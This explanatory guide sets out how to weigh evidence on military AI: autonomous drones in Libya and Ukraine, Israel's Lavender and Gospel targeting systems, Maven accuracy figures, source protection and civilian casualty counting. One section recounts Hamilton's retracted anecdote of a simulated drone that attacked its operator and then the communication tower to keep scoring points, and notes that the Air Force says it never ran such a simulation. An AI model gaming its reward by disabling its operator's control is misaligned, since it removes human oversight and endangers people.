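The UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters loyal to the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets" without needing a data link to an operator.

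The passage has three gaps. The "or" leaves open which kind of drone attacked whom. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do, but doesn't state that a particular Kargu-2 attacked without a link. The passage also doesn't report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. For this part of its report, the Panel listed confidential military sources, UN reporting, two think-tank papers, its own analysis and social media commentary. The passage mentions no examination of a drone's memory or software.

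Some of the press coverage went further than the UN report. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) had a dramatic headline, although the article warned that it wasn't clear whether any soldiers had died in the attack. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal commentary from the US military academy at West Point, made the same point about the UN report and said it reported only a "possible use" of autonomous weapons.

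The manufacturer, STM, disputed the story, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). But The Independent reported that STM had also described the Kargu as using machine learning to select and engage targets. Both statements are weak evidence, because STM had reason to advertise autonomy to buyers and to deny it when accused of building killer robots.

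Wreckage could have shown that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but not, by itself, who or what chose the target. If the same model has one mode in which an operator picks the target on a screen and another in which the software picks it, the airframe, camera and processor would be identical after either kind of attack. Finding them would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it would favor neither explanation. To tell which mode was used, investigators would need a surviving log, a recording of the radio traffic, or a credible account from the unit that launched the drone. On the public evidence, Kargu-2s probably took part in the fighting, but it is unknown whether any of them selected a person to attack.

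### From a chip to an autonomous attack

Ukraine has provided much better physical evidence, because its specialists have recovered many Russian drones, some nearly intact. Researchers have to establish three things about a wreck before they can call the attack autonomous.

| Question | Useful evidence | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Could the hardware support autonomy? | A camera and a powerful processor | The processor may only navigate, or follow a target that a pilot chose |
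| Did the drone carry code for choosing targets? | A recognition model, a list of target types, mission files | The code may be an unused experiment |
| Was the code in control during this attack? | A time-stamped log of the drone's mode and detections | The log may come from another drone or an earlier flight |

#### Hardware

Labels and serial numbers can identify a drone's model and maker, and sometimes its age. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes wreckage from September 2022 that carried the Russian name "Geran-2" and the series letter "M", although Iran had built the drone. Researchers can also trace parts to a supplier, but not always to the buyer.

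The Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software, attracts more attention than any other part. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported one in Russia's V2U drone, and later that month it found another in a Shahed shot down over the Sumy region. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reported that the Shahed also had an infrared camera. Even basic details need checking against photographs, because DroneXL (2025) names the board that held the V2U's processor as a Leetop A203, while TechSpot calls it an A603.

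TechSpot quotes a Ukrainian general who called the new Shahed drone a "digital predator" able to pick its own targets. The same article lists a radio modem among the recovered parts. UAS Vision's *Russia’s New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor* describes a similar wreck whose modem let operators steer it by hand from up to 150 kilometres away. A drone with both an AI processor and a modem could be autonomous, piloted, or piloted until someone jams the link. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, judged at about the same time that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

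Suppose a processor like this is in 90% of drones that choose their own targets and 45% of camera drones that don't. Finding one then has a likelihood ratio of only 2. If researchers began with odds of 1:4 that a drone chose its own targets, the find would raise them to 1:2, which is an increase in probability from 20% to 33%.

A find in August 2026 shows how the claim can become stronger as it is repeated. Ukrainian intelligence discovered a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, and suggested that it might indicate the use of AI. OECD's *Nvidia AI Microcomputer Found in New Russian Missile* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, said without new evidence that the chip "strongly implies AI use". The intelligence service itself emphasized the need for tighter sanctions, as quoted in ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s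 New Monokhrom Missile* (2026).

#### Code

The strongest public case so far is an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a gas station, hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. The New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reported the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team. According to them, operators had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, and its software was to choose the exact target there, most likely propane tanks.

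Several kinds of evidence support this. Investigators found no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation. The Nvidia computer's memory was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said it held terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

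The lack of an antenna or a transmission makes a radio pilot very unlikely. But a drone flying to fixed coordinates would also be silent, as would one that a pilot steered through a fibre-optic cable, though that would normally leave a spool in the wreck. The terrain images explain how the drone could find its way without a pilot, but not whether it could recognize targets. Only the recognition code distinguishes a drone that looks for propane tanks from one that dives at a point on a map. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the Nvidia module "is the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI, but the code is better proof if the officials described it accurately.

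Outsiders have confirmed less than readers of the headlines might think. Officials showed reporters the remains of two similar drones, and Nvidia independently confirmed from photographs that the computers in those two were Jetson Orins. Meduza noted that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The description of the code relies on statements by Ukrainian officials.

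#### Proof that it was switched on

The drone crashed before it reached a target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) explains that it failed to get round a building near the gas station. It may already have locked on to a tank behind the building, or it may still have been following its programmed route. In the first case the targeting software led it into the wall, and in the second the navigation software did. Both would be failures of a drone flying without a pilot, but only the first would be an attack on a target the software had selected.

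The label also depends on the definition. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only a specific group of targets that an operator has selected. A lawyer could argue that the tanks at one chosen gas station are such a group. On that reading, people made the most important decision, to attack a civilian gas station, before the drone took off.

The public evidence makes it close to certain that Russia has put AI-capable computers in several drones, and very likely that some Molniyas carried code for choosing targets. This code was likely running on 6 July, but that has not been established. A log from the fatal drone could settle the question if it recorded the time of each detection and change of mode. Ukraine may not want to publish the whole file, because knowing how the software recognises a tank could help its own forces fool later drones. Ukraine could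 instead let an independent laboratory copy the memory, compute a hash value, confirm that the file came from that wreck, and establish whether the drone had selected a target before it hit the wall.

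## Weighing testimony, leaks and official statements

Armed forces rarely publish the logs of a targeting system, so outside researchers often depend on people who used it. A soldier can describe details that satellite images don't show, such as how long an officer looked at a target before approving it, but may misremember or know only one part of the system.

### Tests for a witness

Six questions help a researcher decide how far to rely on an account:

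1. Did the witness use the system, or only hear about it? Someone who approved targets knows how approval worked but may know little about how engineers trained the software.
2. Does the account include details that another user could confirm or contradict, such as the order of steps on a screen?
3. What does the witness gain? People seldom invent stories that make themselves look careless.
4. Did each witness learn the facts separately? Two colleagues who have discussed an event for months are closer to one witness than to two.
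5. Do any documents support the account? A slide or email from before the dispute is especially useful, because its writer had no accusation to answer.
6. How do the accused reply? Record which claims they deny, which they admit and which they leave unanswered.

Official statements deserve the same questions, starting with whether the speaker has firsthand knowledge. Spokespeople often lack it, because they usually pass on what a unit has told them.

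### Who said what about Gospel and Lavender

The online magazine +972, run by a group of Palestinian and Israeli journalists, investigated two Israeli targeting systems with its partner site Local Call. The first investigation appeared on 30 November 2023, according to a German translation by Emanzipation (2023). It described Gospel, software that proposes buildings to bomb. Longreads' *A mass assassination factory* (2023) takes its title from a former intelligence officer's description of what Gospel made possible. The second, +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), described software that rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant.

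The army's own statements show that it used Gospel, so researchers don't need anonymous testimony to establish this. In a December 2024 investigation, The Washington Post cited a press release of 2 November 2023 in which the army said Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. The army publicized the system's speed four weeks before the critics published. The dispute is about how carefully people checked what the software proposed.

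The Lavender investigation relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets. That direct experience makes their testimony more credible, but not all six supported every claim.

| Claim | Who made it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people | Four of the six officers | The army denied that such a "kill list" existed |
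| Officers checked only that the target was a man | Several officers | One of The Washington Post's sources said the same of "certain times" |
| The check took about 20 seconds | One officer, called B. | The Washington Post's sources gave three minutes to five hours for vetting |
| The software was right about 90% of the time | Several officers, number not given | No published document |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | One officer for each figure | An Israeli human rights group also reported about 15, and the New York Times 20 |

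B. is a fairly credible witness. B. admitted to having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval" during the 20-second checks. B. also defended the software as more trustworthy than a grieving soldier, which someone trying to discredit it would be unlikely to do. But B. was describing their own work, and other reviewers may have taken longer. B. also said that permission to bomb still depended on a check of expected civilian deaths, so the 20 seconds covered only the target's identity.

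Later writers have sometimes made this evidence look broader than it is. Vision of Humanity (2026) quotes one Lavender operator as saying the machine "did it coldly" and attributes the 20-second remark to "another", but B. made both remarks in the original +972 investigation. The April 2024 press coverage also adds little evidence. Fortune (2024) retold the investigation a day after it appeared and noted that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so all three outlets relied on the same six officers.

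The officers also disagreed with one another. Several said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. If both accounts are right, the bombing had almost ended when the approval came. E. may have served in a different unit or counted from a different date, and a reporter could ask E. about this.

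The accounts also conflict on civilians. In the 2023 investigation, a source claimed that the army knew exactly how much collateral damage to expect in every home. In 2024, B. said that in the first week "you didn't really count people" in each house. The earlier source may have treated the software's estimates as a count. Contradictions like these are a reason to keep the six accounts separate. They don't discredit the witnesses, who would probably have removed them if they had agreed on a story.

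### Reading the army's denials

The Israeli army's fullest reply is in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The army denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It did not address the reported 20-second reviews, the 37,000 people reportedly marked as suspects or the reported 90% accuracy rate. It also said analysts were required to examine each target independently, but the officers had complained that people weren't doing this.

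The denial about prediction is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the colonel who headed the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The colonel said the unit ranks the results and sets a threshold. +972 obtained a recording and the slides. The colonel had direct knowledge of the system and was not answering an accusation. Even if the system wasn't Lavender, the lecture contradicts the denial, which covered every such system.

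In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) suggests that both sides may be partly right. The army describes how it designed the process, while the officers describe how people used the tools in the first weeks. This explains most of the conflict between their accounts, but not the army's claim that it had no predictive software.

Elliott also compares the pace of targeting with the number of lawyers available to review it. The Israeli air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Tal Mimran, a former army legal adviser, estimated that at most 50 lawyers served the responsible command, and Elliott guesses that ten were reviewing targets at any time. Each would have had about 17 minutes per target. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a comment below the article that not every target file needs a lawyer's review. This is a good objection, and it makes the 17-minute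 figure weak evidence of carelessness. Cox also complained that unnamed sources call for extreme caution. That is a reason to test each of their claims rather than ignore them.

Officials may also deny something narrower than what a reporter asked about. In November 2023 an Israeli airstrike in Lebanon hit a car and killed three girls and their grandmother. A military spokesperson told the Associated Press that AI had not been used during the strike itself, but would not say whether it had helped select the target. An intelligence officer said AI had helped pinpoint all targets for three years. Both statements could be true, because AI could have helped select the target days before people carried out the strike.

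Official replies can also change. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that journalists asked the army in July 2025 about leaked database figures on how many militants it believed it had killed. The army's first statement did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same figures, the army said it wanted to "rephrase" its answer and called them incorrect. The first reply is probably better evidence, because the army confirmed that the database existed and did not explain the change.

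### What later reporting supported and changed

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents. Three people confirmed that Lavender gave each person a score, and an intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the scores ran from 0 to 100. This is good support, but most of the sources are anonymous, so readers can't rule out that some of them also spoke to +972.

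The Post also reported that checking varied much more. Before the war, the army required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a prediction from Lavender, and it reduced this to one at the outset. Some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without any corroboration, while other reviews lasted hours.

If the target centre had about 300 staff, as the Post reported, it could have given all 37,000 people on the list a short check in the first weeks, but not a long review. At three minutes each, the checks would have taken 1,850 hours, or about half a twelve-hour shift per staff member. At five hours each, they would have taken 185,000 hours, or about 51 shifts per staff member.

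One of the Post's witnesses described a method in enough detail for outsiders to find its flaw. The software estimated the share of a district's population that remained by counting mobile phones connecting to a nearby tower and dividing by the usual population. A result of 25% or less gave a green light, and the case went to a commander. The count misses people without phones. If 1,000 people normally live in a district and 200 phones are still connecting, the software shows 20% and a green light. But if the phones' owners have 300 children with them who carry no phones, half the population is still there. Human Rights Watch (2024) likewise concluded that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

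Outside experts are less useful as witnesses to a system they haven't seen. RUSI's *Gaza civilian deaths test Israel's AI precision claims* (2024) quotes the analyst Noah Sylvia, who thought it unlikely that the Israeli army was using AI with so much autonomy. A few months later, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* acknowledged that the reporting on Lavender had challenged many assumptions, and that nobody could fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

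On this evidence, Lavender very likely scored people, and officers very likely used the scores to choose whom to attack. Some reviewers in the early weeks likely checked little more than the target's sex, but it is unknown how many did so.

### What "90% accurate" can mean

According to +972's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and judged 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The 90% is therefore a measure of precision. If it held for all 37,000 people Lavender selected, 33,300 were correctly identified and 3,700 were wrongly identified.

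The sample adds some uncertainty. If staff checked 300 people and found 270 correct, the 95% interval for the true precision would be about 86% to 93%, which means roughly 2,600 to 5,200 of the 37,000 would be wrong.

"90% accurate" can also mean that a test gives the right answer for 90% of members and 90% of non-members, which leads to a very different result. In this invented example, 30,000 of 1.1 million adults are members of an armed group.

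| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 30,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Flagged | 27,000 | 107,000 |
| Not flagged | 3,000 | 963,000 |

The test flags 134,000 people, and only 27,000 of them are members:

27,000 ÷ 134,000 ≈ 20%

Four in five flagged people are not members, because non-members are so numerous that wrongly flagging 10% of them produces far more flags than the armed group has members. A program that flagged nobody would classify 97% of these adults correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor measure when the people sought are rare.

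Lavender can't have performed like the invented test, because that test flags far more than 37,000 people. In May 2025 the leaked army database listed 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active militants. If there were that many among 1.1 million adults, the reported figure would mean that Lavender correctly marked 33,300 of them, or 70%, and wrongly marked only about one in 280 of the other adults. Software could achieve that with a strict enough threshold, but it is a demanding standard for a program that uses phone contacts and changes of address. The comparison is rough, because the database is from a later date and the journalists could not verify the Hamas documents behind it.

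The changing threshold is a bigger problem for the 90% figure. B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, and that 37,000 was the peak. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20,000 people passed the strict threshold with 90% precision, and a lower one added 17,000 with 70% precision. That would make 2,000 + 5,100 = 7,100 errors, nearly double the 3,700 expected if precision were 90% for all 37,000.

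It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. +972 describes the result as affiliation with Hamas in one place and as membership of its military wing in another. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they could have counted a police officer as a correct result. Even when the name was correct, the person in the house could have been someone else. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes came from militants passing their phones to a relative or someone else.

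### A translation error and its retelling

One officer gave the Associated Press two examples of errors in Israeli intelligence data. In one, software mistranslated an Arabic word into Hebrew. The word can mean either "payment" or the grip on a rocket launcher's tube. The person checking the translation did not notice the mistake at first, and it could have put people who had talked about payments on target lists. The officer, who was there by chance, caught it.

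In the second case, a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals" was the only incriminating evidence in several people's files. It was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 high school students, and the officer caught this too.

These are strong examples because the officer was directly involved and described errors that other staff could look up. They show that bad data reached the people who choose targets, and that careful reviewers sometimes stopped it. They don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many translations the officer read or how many mistakes went unnoticed. The army told the Associated Press that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated conversation used to identify a target. In the first example a reviewer did so and missed the error, so full compliance with the rule would not have caught every mistake.

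The Associated Press wrote only that an error "could have" added people to a target list. When Heidy Khlaaf retold the story to Democracy Now! in August 2026, she said that "payment" had been misread as "payload", a word the AP did not mention, and that people had been put on the list. She was speaking from memory in a live interview, and the main point still held, but a researcher who quoted the interview would report a near miss as something that had happened.

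### How accurate officials say Maven is

In February 2024, Bloomberg reported test figures from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps showing that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Bloomberg added that Maven's figure could fall below 30% in snow. Khlaaf's unsourced range of 30 to 60% for military AI closely matches these numbers and may come from them. If so, it describes one American system in early 2024, not military AI in general.

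The figures are fairly credible because the corps was one of Maven's keenest users and had little reason to make it look worse than its own soldiers. They are hard to interpret without the test report, because "60% correct" could mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 vehicles, or that 60 of every 100 objects it marked had the right label. The software has also had more than two years of updates since then.

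If the figures mean that Maven finds 60% of objects and an analyst working alone finds 84%, the number found together depends heavily on how the analyst uses Maven. If the analyst searches the same images independently and finds 84% of the objects Maven missed, together they find about 94 of every 100 (60 + 0.84 × 40). If the analyst looks only at the places Maven has marked, they find at most 60, fewer than the analyst would have found alone.

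Other official statements about Maven are mostly about quantity. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* quotes an American official named Moore, who said that the military had been using computer vision to identify possible threats and had "more opportunities to target". Because Moore spoke on the record, this is good evidence that the military used the technology, but it doesn't show how many of the opportunities were real threats.

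### The drone that never attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, told a London conference about a simulated drone whose software earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missiles. A human operator could forbid an attack. By Hamilton's account, the drone attacked the operator because it lost points whenever the operator refused. Engineers then deducted points for attacking the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

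The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, published a summary of the talk, and news sites around the world soon reported the simulation as a real event. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military that the Air Force had never run.

Hamilton hadn't given a date, a unit or the name of the software, and nobody had asked whether he had seen the test himself. He seemed an ideal witness because he was senior, worked in the right field, and told a story that could only embarrass his own service. The dozens of articles added no evidence because they all came from one talk. Reporters could have discovered the problem by emailing Hamilton before publication.

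It is very unlikely that the simulation Hamilton described took place, because no log or second witness has appeared in more than three years. The Air Force's denial would be weak evidence by itself, and Hamilton may have felt pressure to retract. His story was plausible because engineers know of software that earns a high score in ways its designers didn't intend, but that doesn't show that this simulation happened.

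### Protecting a source

The details that make testimony convincing can also identify the witness. Describing a source as "an officer at the target centre" reveals little if 300 people work there, but adding that the source speaks Arabic and was on duty the night a certain error occurred could narrow the possibilities to four people. Researchers can instead describe the kind of access a source had and explain why the source is anonymous. The Associated Press, for example, interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, including three reserve intelligence officers, and explained that most were not authorised to discuss sensitive operations.

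A source should make contact from a personal device, away from work, through an encrypted service that keeps few records. Encryption hides the content of a message, but an employer may still see that someone opened a newspaper's website on an office computer. Reporters can store sources' names separately from their notes, or not write them down at all.

Showing a leaked document to officials can expose the person who leaked it. In 2017 reporters at The Intercept showed US officials a copy of a secret report to verify it. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out. An audit found that six people had printed it, and only one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the outlet from a work computer. She was sentenced to five years and three months in prison. A reporter who wants a reply from officials can paraphrase the document instead of sending it.

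Censorship affects testimony too. +972 Magazine's *Israeli military censor bans highest number of articles in over a decade* reports that the censor barred 613 articles in 2023 and removed parts of another 2,703. A vague passage in an Israeli article may therefore result from censorship rather than a weak source.

Leaked company records can be safer for sources and easier to confirm. The Associated Press used internal data to show that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen to nearly 200 times its pre-war level. About three months later, Fortune reported that Microsoft had publicly acknowledged its deep involvement in the war, apparently for the first time.

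### Whistleblower law and secret work

American law protects service members from retaliation if they report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. A similar law covers employees of defence contractors, but excludes work for intelligence agencies. Since 1998, intelligence staff have been able to take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, but the definition of that term excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An analyst who reports that software wrongly flags one person in ten might therefore be told that the acceptable error rate is a policy matter.

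None of these laws protects someone who gives classified information to a journalist. Prosecutors can charge that person under the Espionage Act of 1917, which has no public-interest defence. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst who leaked documents about drone strikes, received 45 months in prison in 2021.

California's 2025 law on advanced AI models protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but its definition of such a risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. So an engineer worried about a lawful military use of a model may not be covered.

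Britain's whistleblower law excludes the armed forces and the intelligence services, and its Official Secrets Act has no public-interest defence. In Israel, according to The Washington Post, describing military technology without government approval is a crime. In 2011, an Israeli court sentenced Anat Kamm, a former soldier, to four and a half years in prison for giving secret documents to the newspaper Haaretz. A higher court later reduced her sentence. The reporter, Uri Blau, received four months of community service.

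The risks to leakers and the reporters they talk to grew in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 the US attorney general withdrew a policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in leak investigations. That October the Pentagon introduced press rules that let it treat reporters who sought unauthorised information as security risks, and most major news organisations gave up their passes. In November Israeli police arrested the army's former chief lawyer, Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, who had admitted approving the leak of a video that appeared to show soldiers abusing a detainee.

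In January 2026, FBI agents investigating a government contractor searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took her phone, two laptops and a smartwatch. Natanson had recently written about gathering more than a thousand sources across the federal workforce. A search like this can expose people who have nothing to do with the case, so researchers should regularly delete contact details they no longer need. They have to do so before an investigation begins, because destroying records afterwards can be a crime.

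## Measuring the results of strikes

Outside researchers can study the results of strikes even when the targeting software is secret, because bombed houses are visible and neighbours can name the people who died in them. With enough of these cases, researchers can estimate how often strikes kill civilians and compare the result with the official figure. Working out whether AI changed that rate is much harder.

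### How casualty recorders work

Casualty recording means documenting each person killed by armed violence. Every Casualty Counts, an organisation that sets standards for the work, lists what recorders try to establish: the victim's name, age and sex, the date and place, the weapon, and who used it. Airwars has applied the method to 12 conflicts, and Airwars' *Casualty Recording* page counts 12,550 incidents and 77,340 deaths. In outline, it works like this:

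1. **Collect.** Staff read local-language news and social media every day and log each claim that a strike harmed civilians.
2. **Preserve.** They search for everything else about the same event and archive it.
3. **Locate.** An "exact location" requires images of the damage that match a satellite picture. A report that names a school isn't enough, because the bomb may have landed next door.
4. **Match.** They look for a declared or likely strike nearby on the same day. Official locations are often vague, since the US-led coalition in Iraq and Syria generally named only the largest town in a province.
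5. **Grade.** They rate how well the sources support the claim.
6. **Give a range.** They publish the lowest and highest credible number of deaths.

Airwars' *Methodology* defines the main grades as follows.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | An armed force has accepted responsibility |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources, and a likely or confirmed strike nearby |
| Weak | A single source |
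| Contested | Sources blame different forces |
| Discounted | The dead were fighters, another force was responsible, or probably no civilian was harmed |

The choice of which grades of evidence to include can affect the estimated death toll more than the uncertainty about any one strike. In Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, incidents graded confirmed or fair since 2007 total 91 to 167 civilian deaths. Including every local allegation raises the range to 244 to 407. The US military has confirmed five deaths.

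Totals from different wars aren't always comparable, since the standards for grading incidents can differ. In Gaza, Airwars grades an incident as "fair" if just one source names the attacker, because local reports rarely identify who was bombing.

Official admissions partly check outside records of civilian deaths. The Pentagon has accepted killing more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen in 2025, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars had already documented the U.S. campaign there strike by strike. This is good evidence that outside recorders find real deaths, but it doesn't show how many of their unconfirmed claims are wrong.

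### A survey of 103 airstrikes in Iraq

Recorders who start from reports of harm miss strikes that hurt nobody and deaths that nobody posted about, so they can count victims but can't easily calculate the share of strikes that cause harm. Khan and Gopal (2017) avoided this problem in *The Uncounted*, an investigation for the New York Times, by starting from the strikes.

The two journalists chose three areas of northern Iraq that the Islamic State had held: the centre of the small town of Shura, the centre of Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood of eastern Mosul. They visited all 103 sites in these areas that aircraft had hit during the group's rule. To avoid missing any, they worked from house to house and compared satellite images from before and after. They excluded buildings that residents had demolished in revenge or that ground fighting had destroyed. At each site they interviewed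 witnesses and searched the rubble for bomb fragments and traces of fighters. They then checked every reported death with local officials, security forces or health workers.

The Iraqi air force had also bombed these places. To separate its strikes from the coalition's, Khan and Gopal gave the coordinates to American analysts at the air base in Qatar where the campaign was run. The analysts compared the coordinates with the coalition's strike log and called a strike "probable" if the log had an entry within 50 metres.

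| Strikes included | Number | Killed civilians | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 m of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 (20%) | At least 21 |
| Within 600 m of one | 65 | 15 (23%) | At least 54 |
| All sites, either air force | 103 | About one in five | 75 |

The coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. The rate measured on the ground was 31 times as high.

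The strictest sample is small, and six out of 30 gives a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 39%. Even 8% is 12 times the official rate. The ratio of 31 may still be too high for Iraq as a whole, because people lived in all three survey areas, while the 14,000 strikes presumably included many on vehicles and positions in open country. A comparison within the survey areas avoids this problem. In Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), Khan said that the coalition had not acknowledged any of the 75 deaths.

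Other features of the sample probably lowered the rate. It left out western Mosul, where the bombing may have killed the most civilians. It also left out every strike after December 2016, when the coalition let more ground commanders call in aircraft. Families of Islamic State members had fled or were in camps, so nobody could report their children's deaths. Gopal also thought the coalition had better informants in this region than in western Iraq.

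The survey also helped explain the errors. In about a third of the deadly strikes, the victims were near a genuine target. In about half, the journalists could find no target nearby. One informant had seen a mortar under some trees and reported its position. By the time aircraft attacked, the fighters had moved it, and the bombs killed members of a family living nearby.

### The military's own files

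Khan continued the work using the military's internal reviews of alleged civilian deaths. The New York Times requested them in March 2017, sued, and began publishing its findings in December 2021. The first article, reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, drew on 1,311 of at least 2,866 reviews of strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the 1,311 allegations credible, meaning that the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians.

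The Times sent reporters to the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. They often confirmed the basic facts in a file but found a very different death toll. American forces had reported killing 85 fighters at Tokhar in northern Syria. The reporters found that the bombs had hit houses where villagers were sheltering and killed more than 120 of them.

The files show why the military's count was so low. Its reviewers interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. They regularly dismissed allegations because video showed no bodies in the rubble, even when the video was too short to settle the question. Africa Command used a similar method. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports that the command assessed 37 allegations from Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any civilian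 witnesses.

Researchers at Airwars (2023) coded the released files for recurring mistakes, which included poor video. In Ramadi in 2015, analysts saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object", which turned out to be a child. Reviewers noticed the child only when they replayed the footage on a 62-inch screen. Airwars had by then recorded at least 8,198 civilian deaths from the coalition's campaign, while the coalition had admitted 1,437.

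The survey and the files are strong evidence that outsiders can check an official error rate and find it far too low. They also provide a rough baseline for strikes without AI, because Maven reached Iraq and Syria only in December 2017. People with drones, lawyers and weeks of planning were already mistaking families for fighters. A wrong target in a later, AI-assisted strike therefore does not by itself show that the software was to blame.

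### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which The Intercept published with Airwars, is the most direct attempt to measure AI's effect on civilians. Which strikes Maven assisted is classified, so the study compares all alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there with all those in the two years after. Airwars' version of the article, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), takes the arrival date from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who reported that Maven reached the American special forces at Baledogle airbase in December 2017.

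Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, from 25 to 79, but much of the increase came with the rise in strikes from 64 to 153. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths match the growth in strikes, and about 19 match the higher toll per strike.

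The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. The share went from about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) to 31 or 32 of 153 (a little over one in five). If the underlying rate hadn't changed, a difference at least this large would still appear about a quarter of the time.

The counts also seem to include some weak claims. Deaths in the two periods add up to at least 104 over four years, but Airwars' minimum for confirmed and fair incidents in Somalia since 2007 is 91. Either the study included lower-graded incidents, or Airwars has since revised its archive. Repeating the comparison with only confirmed and fair incidents would show whether the increase depends on single-source reports.

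### What else changed in Somalia

Even if the increase were certain, it would not show that Maven caused it. Somalia in 2017 had several confounders, which are other factors that change along with the suspected cause and could produce the same result.

The rules for strikes changed first, in March 2017, when President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. This removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. General Donald Bolduc, who then led American special forces in Africa, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically" and that this led to strikes the command would not have carried out before. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve attacks. A campaign that expands from bombing leaders on empty roads to also bombing fighters in villages will probably kill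 more civilians, whatever software its analysts use.

Politics also strongly affects the number of strikes. Task & Purpose, citing Airwars, reports 219 American airstrikes in Somalia during Trump's first term and 51 during Biden's four years. The number fell by three-quarters even though Maven spread through the US military in the Biden years, which suggests that software was not the main influence on the pace of bombing. It rose again under Trump, to at least 104 in the first 11 months of 2026 (DeCamp 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

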